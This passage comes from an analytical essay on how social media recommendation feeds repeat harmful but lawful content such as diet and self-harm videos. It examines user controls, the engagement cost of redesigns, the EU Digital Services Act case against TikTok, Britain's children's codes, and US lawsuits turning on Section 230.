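Language models let people write requests such as "no more videos about losing weight, but keep the recipes". In December 2025 Instagram introduced a page that lists the topics it has inferred a person likes in its video feed and lets them add or remove some. Threads, Meta's competitor to X, followed in February 2026 with Dear Algo, which adjusts a person's feed for three days after they write a post describing what they want to see.

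This fixes the main defect of topic sliders, because the person no longer depends on the platform's list of topics. But Dear Algo has two drawbacks for sensitive subjects. The request is a public post, so someone with an eating disorder would have to announce the problem to get help with it. The request also lasts only three days, which is long enough for someone avoiding the result of a match but too short for an illness that lasts years.

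*Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* describes a private version, a research tool that builds a written profile of a person's interests, discusses with them which parts cause discomfort and then hides recommendations that match those parts. Its creators tested it with 24 people for a week and found it effective. The trial was too small and too short to show whether the tool would protect someone through a relapse, but an editable profile has a clear advantage over a button because people can see what the system has inferred about them and correct it.

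The program also works after the platform has chosen its recommendations. If it hides ten weight-loss videos out of forty recommendations, thirty remain, and the platform may keep selecting weight-loss videos. A control inside the platform could replace the hidden videos with other candidates.

Even when a system understands a user's request, its designers still have to decide what that request can override. If someone asks for fewer diet videos but watches every one that still appears, a system trained on engagement will keep predicting long viewing times for them. The request has to either set a limit on the ranking or count for more than the predicted viewing time.

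### When a person asks for what hurts them

Controls help only the people who use them, and most people don't change their settings, as with Meta's optional reminders for teenagers. The people who most need a control may also be the least able to use it, as some of the young women on TikTok found.

A harder problem arises when people do use the controls. A person in distress may ask for more videos about extreme thinness, and a plain-language control makes that easier than training the feed by watching. The platform would then have a clear request for lawful material that is likely to hurt that person. The two-selves model explains why neither the request nor the viewing settles what the person wants.

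Platforms could make restrictions easy to add and slow to remove. Someone could block weight-loss videos immediately, but a request to lift the block would take effect only after three days, by which time they might have changed their mind. People already use similar delays to limit their gambling. The platform would be following the user's own decision and wouldn't have to diagnose anyone.

The delay isn't perfect, because the illness can also make someone want to block things. On a bad day, someone might block recovery videos and be unable to get them back until the weekend. The platform could therefore apply the delay only to topics it has reason to think are dangerous in large amounts. The delay also protects only people who have at some point been well enough to set the block, so everyone else still needs default limits.

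### What a redesign costs the platform

A platform is more likely to adopt a better ranking if it loses little by doing so. The experimental results on the size of that loss are mixed.

| Change | Effect on use | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding toxic posts for six weeks | Facebook time down 9.2%; smaller losses on Twitter and YouTube | Volunteers who mostly used desktop computers |
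| Five new rankings for six months | Facebook −22 seconds a day, Reddit −12, X +19 | Desktop only |
| Moving hostile posts down on X for a week | Somewhat less time and fewer likes | A short test, and the first analysis found no clear change |
| Redesigned Bluesky feed for eight weeks | No detectable change in logins | Participants had to log in |

The first row comes from *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025), which used a browser extension to hide toxic posts, comments and replies from some of 742 volunteers. The extension hid 7 percent of what those people would have seen. Facebook showed them 27 percent fewer advertisements, and Twitter 6 percent fewer. A separate test with 4,120 people suggests why. People who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to open the comments, although there were signs that they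 would want to be paid more to read further hateful posts. They were curious about something they would rather not have seen, so a platform that counts clicks benefits from showing them content that leaves them worse off.

The 2024 version of Piccardi and colleagues' paper on the hostile-posts experiment reports no significant change in engagement. News coverage of the published version describes a small drop in activity. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with fewer hostile posts in their feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* adds that they engaged slightly more often with the posts they did see.

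The result for X in the six-month experiment is the most surprising, because it means the platform's own ranking didn't maximise even the time people spent there. The researchers don't know why. The result doesn't show that better rankings never reduce time spent, since time on Facebook and Reddit fell, and one of the five rankings reduced time on X as well.

A loss of 9.2 percent would exceed the 5 percent that TikTok's leaders were willing to accept from screen-time tools. In the study that hid toxic posts, people spent about 14 minutes a day on Facebook on desktop computers. If participants in the six-month experiment used it about as much, their loss of 22 seconds a day was about 2.6 percent, which is below that limit. Reordering posts may therefore be easier for a company to accept than hiding them, with similar or better results for users.

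Competition makes companies more cautious about changing their feeds. The people whose feeds no longer showed toxic posts spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other websites, including other social networks. A company that improves its feed alone may therefore lose some viewing time to competitors. A common requirement would leave users with fewer places to find the same material, but companies could still lose some viewing time because people could also put down their phones.

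A feed that people enjoy more could benefit a platform even if each visit is shorter, because users who would otherwise quit might stay for months or years. Brady argues in Kellogg Insight that pursuing short-term engagement is reaching diminishing returns. The higher enjoyment on Bluesky is consistent with that, but a study that required daily logins for eight weeks can't establish it. A company could find out by leaving a random group of users on the new ranking for a year and counting how many remain.

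Few people's feeds contain much eating disorder or self-harm material, so changing how it is ranked should reduce total viewing time much less than changing how political material is ranked. Suppose 10 of 1,000 users receive a lot of this material and spend three times as long on the app as everyone else. If a redesign cut their viewing time by 30 percent and left the other 990 users unaffected, total viewing time would fall by about 0.9 percent.

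## Checking a recommender against the law

Companies have little commercial reason to give up viewing time, so the law partly determines how far they protect a small group of users. The European Union requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their recommenders create. Britain sets out what platforms should keep out of children's feeds. The United States has no comparable national law, and platforms there mainly face lawsuits from people and states over harm they say has already happened.

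### Five articles of the Digital Services Act

The strictest duties in the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). Five of the Act's articles matter most for recommenders.

| Article | Applies to | Duty | What an assessor would check |
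|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms, except the smallest | Explain the main ranking parameters and any options for changing them | Whether the explanation matches how the feed behaves |
| 28 | Platforms open to minors, except the smallest | Take appropriate and proportionate measures for minors' privacy, safety and security | How a 14-year-old's feed differs from an adult's |
| 34 | The largest services | Assess systemic risks every year and before major changes | Whether the assessment covers what the recommender does over many videos |
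| 35 | The largest services | Reduce those risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective measures | Before-and-after figures for what users received |
| 38 | The largest services | Offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling | How many steps it takes to find, and whether the choice lasts |

A platform can comply with Article 27 and still reveal little about its ranking. *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, explains that a platform must describe the relative importance of its parameters but need not list all of them or publish their weights. The platform could tell users that viewing time matters more than the "not interested" button without saying whether it matters twice or fifty times as much.

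Profiling, in Article 38, means the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. Offering a feed without profiling is of little use if people can't find the setting. *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*, from the DSA Observatory, explains that where a platform's terms mention such options, Article 27 requires the platform to make them easy to access. In March, EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, complained that YouTube had made its option for a feed without profiling counter-intuitive and hard to reach.

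Article 28 is broad, so the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, published more than 60 pages of guidelines on it in July 2025. The recommended measures include adapting recommenders to reduce minors' exposure to harmful content, according to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026). The guidelines are not binding, so a platform may protect minors differently if it can show that its approach works.

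Articles 34 and 35 come closest to addressing recommendations that hurt some viewers. The systemic risks they cover include harm to minors, public health and mental well-being, and Article 34 lists recommender design as a factor to assess. A video can contribute to such a risk without being illegal or even close to breaking a platform's rules.

### What TikTok's risk report measured

TikTok's 2025 risk assessment describes a risk correctly but doesn't measure it. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) checked the assessment against both articles. TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what a person sees, and that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even when every video follows the rules.

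But TikTok gives one set of ratings to its whole "Online Engagement Risks" category, which also includes spending too long on the app, comparing oneself with others and dangerous challenges. It rates the category's severity as medium-high and its probability as likely, and concludes that its safeguards reduce the overall risk from medium-high to medium. An assessor can't tell from these ratings how likely repeated recommendations are to harm anyone, or whether minors face a greater risk than adults.

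Isola also found that TikTok's evidence for the lower rating doesn't match the safeguard. TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but its main protection against repetition, dispersion, deals with videos that don't break the rules. If TikTok removed 20 percent more videos than the year before, its removal figures would improve even if someone with depression still received 18 lawful videos about depression in every 40.

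Better evidence would be the number of people who received more than, say, ten videos a day on one sensitive topic, with and without dispersion. TikTok may already have such data. According to Martin (2026), *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, a news report in The Record, an internal TikTok review obtained by Bloomberg shows that the company kept about 10 percent of users in a control group that did not get changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The control group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

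The review doesn't establish that the changes would have saved him. A company needs a control group to find out whether a safeguard works, and an assessor should ask for the results. But once the company has good evidence that the safeguard helps, keeping it from millions of people is hard to justify, so the assessor should also ask how long the test ran and what would have ended it.

### The Commission's case against TikTok's feed

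On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Act. The announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which interacting with one kind of video brings more of the same. It gives sadness, isolation and body image as examples of subjects that can become harmful through repetition. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed this risk (Article 34) or taken reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against it (Article 35).

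Officials told reporters that they had obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, and that mental-health and system-design specialists had helped them study about 20,000 videos. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including "what I eat in a day" diaries. According to Martin, one official said the investigators hadn't needed the exact algorithm. That is plausible, because Article 35 concerns what the safeguards achieve, and investigators can observe much of that in the feed.

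The Commission concluded that dispersion doesn't reduce repetition enough, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that "not interested" stops working after a while. It also found that TikTok gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something. The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) lists the changes that the Commission wants:

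- TikTok should rely more on what users explicitly say they want.
- It should stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations.
- It should make its controls easier to find and use.
- It should test the algorithm regularly.

TikTok rejected the findings. It said the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distorted how the platform works, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), a Reuters report. It also said it gives users direct control over what they see. TikTok didn't identify which claims it considers wrong in the statement.

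Independent research, including the TikTok audit by Jamie and colleagues and the young women's accounts of pressing "not interested", supports much of the Commission's description. But the Commission keeps its specific testing methods secret so that platforms can't design around them, so outsiders can't check what baseline it used or how much repetition it considered harmful. TikTok can examine the evidence in the Commission's file and may find weaknesses in it.

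TikTok will probably find the demand about viewing time the hardest to accept. The demand is well founded, since viewing time can't be used to tell enjoyment from compulsion. But most people watch far more videos than they like or share, so without viewing time the feed would probably get worse at finding harmless videos they enjoy. Likes can mislead too, since someone who is ill may like the videos that hurt them. TikTok could argue that an effective limit on repetition would be more proportionate because it would leave most people's feeds almost unchanged. That argument would be more persuasive if TikTok could show that its existing limit works.

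### Preliminary findings are not decisions

The November announcement sets out the Commission's case, not a ruling that TikTok broke the law. TikTok can reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can issue a non-compliance decision and fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion. Isola told Stokel-Walker that the process after earlier findings had taken a year or more.

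The Commission had already issued three related sets of preliminary findings in 2026.

| Month | Service | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| February | TikTok | Addictive design |
| July | Instagram and Facebook | Addictive design |
| July | TikTok | Safety of minors' accounts |
| November | TikTok | Repeated recommendation of similar videos |

The February case covered infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* reports that the Commission asked TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the Commission's account of its platform "categorically false and entirely meritless". The July findings against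 Meta also concerned infinite scroll and autoplay, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). A separate inquiry into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram is still open.

These cases overlap, but they call for different evidence. An assessor would judge addictive design by how long people stay and whether they can stop when they want to, and rabbit holes by how similar the videos are and how many of them one person gets. A platform could fix either problem without fixing the other, for example by making people tap for each new video but still showing them one diet video after another.

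In September 2026 the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which Martin reports would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Much would depend on the word "solely". A platform that adds a quality term, *vq*, to its engagement score and sets *v* close to zero no longer uses engagement alone, but its ranking will hardly change. An assessor would have to check how often the extra term changes which videos a child gets.

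### The British children's codes

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 is more specific about what children should not see. It divides lawful material that harms children into categories and requires different treatment for each. In April 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, published codes of practice with practical measures for meeting these duties, and the duties took effect that July. A platform that follows the codes counts as complying. It may use other measures if it can show that they meet the duties.

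| Kind of material | Examples | What the codes ask of children's feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Primary priority content | Pornography; encouragement of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | Leave it out |
| Priority content | Bullying, hateful abuse, serious violence, dangerous challenges | Make it much less prominent |
| Other harmful material that Ofcom identified | Content that promotes despair or shames body types | Make it much less prominent |

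These measures apply to platforms that assess their own risk of the material concerned as medium or high. They cover items likely to belong to a category, so a platform shouldn't wait for a moderator to confirm each one. Large platforms with several such risks should also let children give negative feedback on recommendations and use that feedback.

An assessor would first check how the platform establishes users' ages. Ofcom expects platforms with these risks to use highly effective age checks, and typing in a date of birth doesn't qualify. A feed that protects only users who say they are 13 would fall short. The assessor would then count how many videos that should be excluded still reach children, and check how far downranked videos have dropped in the feed, since the multiplier alone doesn't show this.

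In the British retest of YouTube described earlier, the campaign group judged videos against YouTube's rules and classed one recommendation in ten as harmful. Any of those videos that encouraged eating disorders by the Act's definition should not have been in a child's recommendations, but an assessor would have to label them again using that definition before treating the result as evidence of a breach.

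The codes fit a feed of lawful diet videos less well. A smoothie recipe doesn't belong to any of the categories, however many such recipes a child sees, and the recommender measures don't set a general cap on repetition. The platform should still consider harm from repeated exposure in its risk assessment. The European approach goes further here, since the Commission built its TikTok case around videos that would each pass a check on their own. The European approach also covers adults, whereas the British measures for lawful content in feeds protect only children.

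Under the codes, providers of large general search engines should filter out primary priority content, or rank it lower, for users they believe to be children. They should also show crisis information for searches about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and let people report harmful search suggestions. None of these measures requires knowing why a child is searching.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Its first penalties were much smaller and were for simpler failures, which regulators can prove fairly easily. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering requests for information, and in December it fined AVS Group, which runs pornography sites, £1 million over inadequate age checks. These cases set no precedent for how far down a child's feed a platform must move a harmful video.

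Britain has since announced a social media ban for under-16s (LaCasse, *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*). If the ban keeps younger children off these platforms, the feed measures will mainly protect 16- and 17-year-olds there. Younger children who get round the ban by posing as adults could also lose the protection of a child's feed.

### Whose act is a recommendation?

American law has no equivalent of these duties, so an assessor first has to ask whether anyone can sue over a recommendation. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posted. If a user posts a libel, the injured person can generally sue the user but not the site. The First Amendment separately protects speech, including editorial choices, from government restriction, which can include a court's award of damages.

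Both protections depend on what a recommendation is.

| How a court might see a recommendation | Section 230 | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing what other people posted | Protects the platform | The court may not need to consider it |
| The platform's own expression | Doesn't protect it | May protect it |
| A feature of a product, with no message of its own | Doesn't protect it | Gives weaker protection, or none |

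In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that limited how platforms could moderate posts. It sent the cases back to the lower courts without a final ruling. But the majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. The majority left open whether this also applies to a feed whose algorithm responds only to users' behaviour, without applying any content standards of the platform's own.

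That exception could matter a great deal for engagement-based ranking, although few large feeds respond to behaviour alone. Platforms also remove some posts and demote others. If courts protect only the parts of a ranking that apply editorial standards, the formula that predicts viewing time may get less protection than the demotions. A company could then strengthen its First Amendment defence by adding quality standards to its ranking.

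About eight weeks later, a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to Section 230 in *Anderson v. TikTok*. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died after attempting the "Blackout Challenge", which TikTok had recommended on her For You page. Section 230 protects platforms only from liability for other people's speech. The court held that if a platform's selection of content is its own expression, it is also the platform's own speech, so Section 230 doesn't protect it. Nylah's mother could therefore pursue claims about the recommendation, but the court didn't decide whether TikTok was liable.

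The judges also distinguished the feed from search. If the girl had found the video by searching for it, they wrote, TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's videos than a promoter of them. The distinction makes sense when a person types a query unprompted and gets matching results. It is harder to apply when the app suggests the query or an earlier search shapes the feed. An assessor should therefore keep records of how a person reached a video.

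Other courts disagree. In 2025 a different federal appeals court, in *M.P. v. Meta*, held that Section 230 blocked a claim that Facebook's ranking had helped radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. The court treated arranging posts as part of publishing them. The Supreme Court has not settled the conflict, so whether Section 230 blocks such a claim can depend on where someone sues.

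### The American cases of 2026

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's law against unfair business practices. The penalty was $375 million, the maximum of $5,000 for each of about 75,000 violations. Within a day of that verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). The Los Angeles judge had let the case proceed because it concerned product design, not speech. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

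An engineer can't tell from the Los Angeles award how much of the harm came from recommendations, because the case also concerned features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The award also doesn't bind other courts. The lawsuit was a test case among thousands pending, and its main effect so far may have been on how much companies will pay to settle. Meta settled with both teenagers in the next Los Angeles trial in October, leaving Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only defendant.

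New Mexico's case continued without a jury before Judge Bryan Biedscheid, who on 6 August ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm, including $420 million for treating young people. rawveg's *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* quotes the order at length. The judge found that Meta's platforms were "a cause of and substantial contributing factor to" the state's youth mental health crisis. He rejected the Section 230 defence because the state's claim was about the platforms' design, not what users had posted. He limited some product features but expressly declined to order any change to the design of Meta's algorithms.

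| Case | Outcome | What it required of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico jury, March | $375 million penalty | Nothing |
| Los Angeles jury, March | $6 million to one woman; Meta has appealed | Nothing |
| New Mexico judge, August | $567 million fund and some product limits | The judge declined to order changes |
| Settlements with nearly every state and territory, August | Up to $18 billion | Meta agreed to change how its apps work for teenagers |

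A separate New Mexico case is easy to confuse with these. In October a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech, so the penalty doesn't measure harm from recommendations. Meta said it would appeal.

The August order therefore leaves Meta free to keep using the same ranking in New Mexico and to treat the payment as a business expense. A large enough payment can still change a company's behaviour, especially if other states can demand similar ones, but it doesn't give engineers a target to meet. The settlements with the other states are potentially more useful for finding out whether teenagers' feeds have improved, because an assessor can check whether Meta made the promised changes and what effect they had.

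European officials said their November case also went further than TikTok's recent settlement with Alabama. According to Martin, they described the settlement as not going "as deep" into the recommendation system. American courts have so far been more willing to find harm than to order changes to the ranking.

### Does liability for design become liability for speech?

Critics argue that the distinction between design and content is false. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick, who is no admirer of Meta, asks readers to imagine an Instagram on which every video shows paint drying. It would have the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, but nobody would get hooked or sue. Masnick concludes that the features do harm only through the content they deliver, so a lawsuit about the features is about the content. Eric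 Goldman, a law professor, similarly calls the line between design choices and decisions about publishing other people's material "illusory".

The worry extends beyond Meta, because every forum orders its posts somehow, if only by putting the newest first, and every search engine ranks its results. If someone could sue over any such choice by calling it design, Section 230 would protect very little. A volunteer who runs a recovery forum can't afford years of litigation as a large company can, and might decide it is safest to ban the subject or close the forum. The people who found help there would then lose it.

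The New Mexico judge answered that the state had sued over what Meta built, not over what its users had said. The paint-drying example doesn't fully refute this, because it shows that harm requires content but not that content is enough to cause harm. One diet video a week may have no effect on a person who would be harmed by thirty in an evening. The videos are the same in both cases, but the platform chose how many to show, and the people who made them usually couldn't have known what else the person was watching.

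But the answer works better for some remedies than others. A useful test is how much the platform would have to know about a video to comply.

| Remedy | What the platform must know about each video |
|---|---|
| No notifications at night | Nothing |
| Autoplay off by default | Nothing |
| No use of viewing time in ranking | Nothing |
| A daily cap on any one topic | Which videos are alike |
| A daily cap on diet videos | Which videos are about dieting |
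| Removal of harmful videos | Which videos are harmful |

The claim that the law regulates design is fairly convincing for the first three, although any change to the ranking also changes which videos people see. A cap that applies equally to cookies, football and depression is similar to those three. A cap on diet videos alone requires someone to decide that diet deserves special treatment, and a court could reasonably see that as regulating speech. Unfortunately, the narrower cap may also be the better remedy, since it protects the people at risk without restricting someone who wants forty videos about football.

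Masnick's concern about small sites is harder to answer, because a jury decides whether a design was negligent only after the harm has happened. A platform that can't predict the verdict has a reason to avoid whole subjects. Written rules reduce that uncertainty, especially if they exempt small services, as parts of the European Act do, and say in advance what counts as enough protection. In the United States, such rules would still have to survive a First Amendment challenge.
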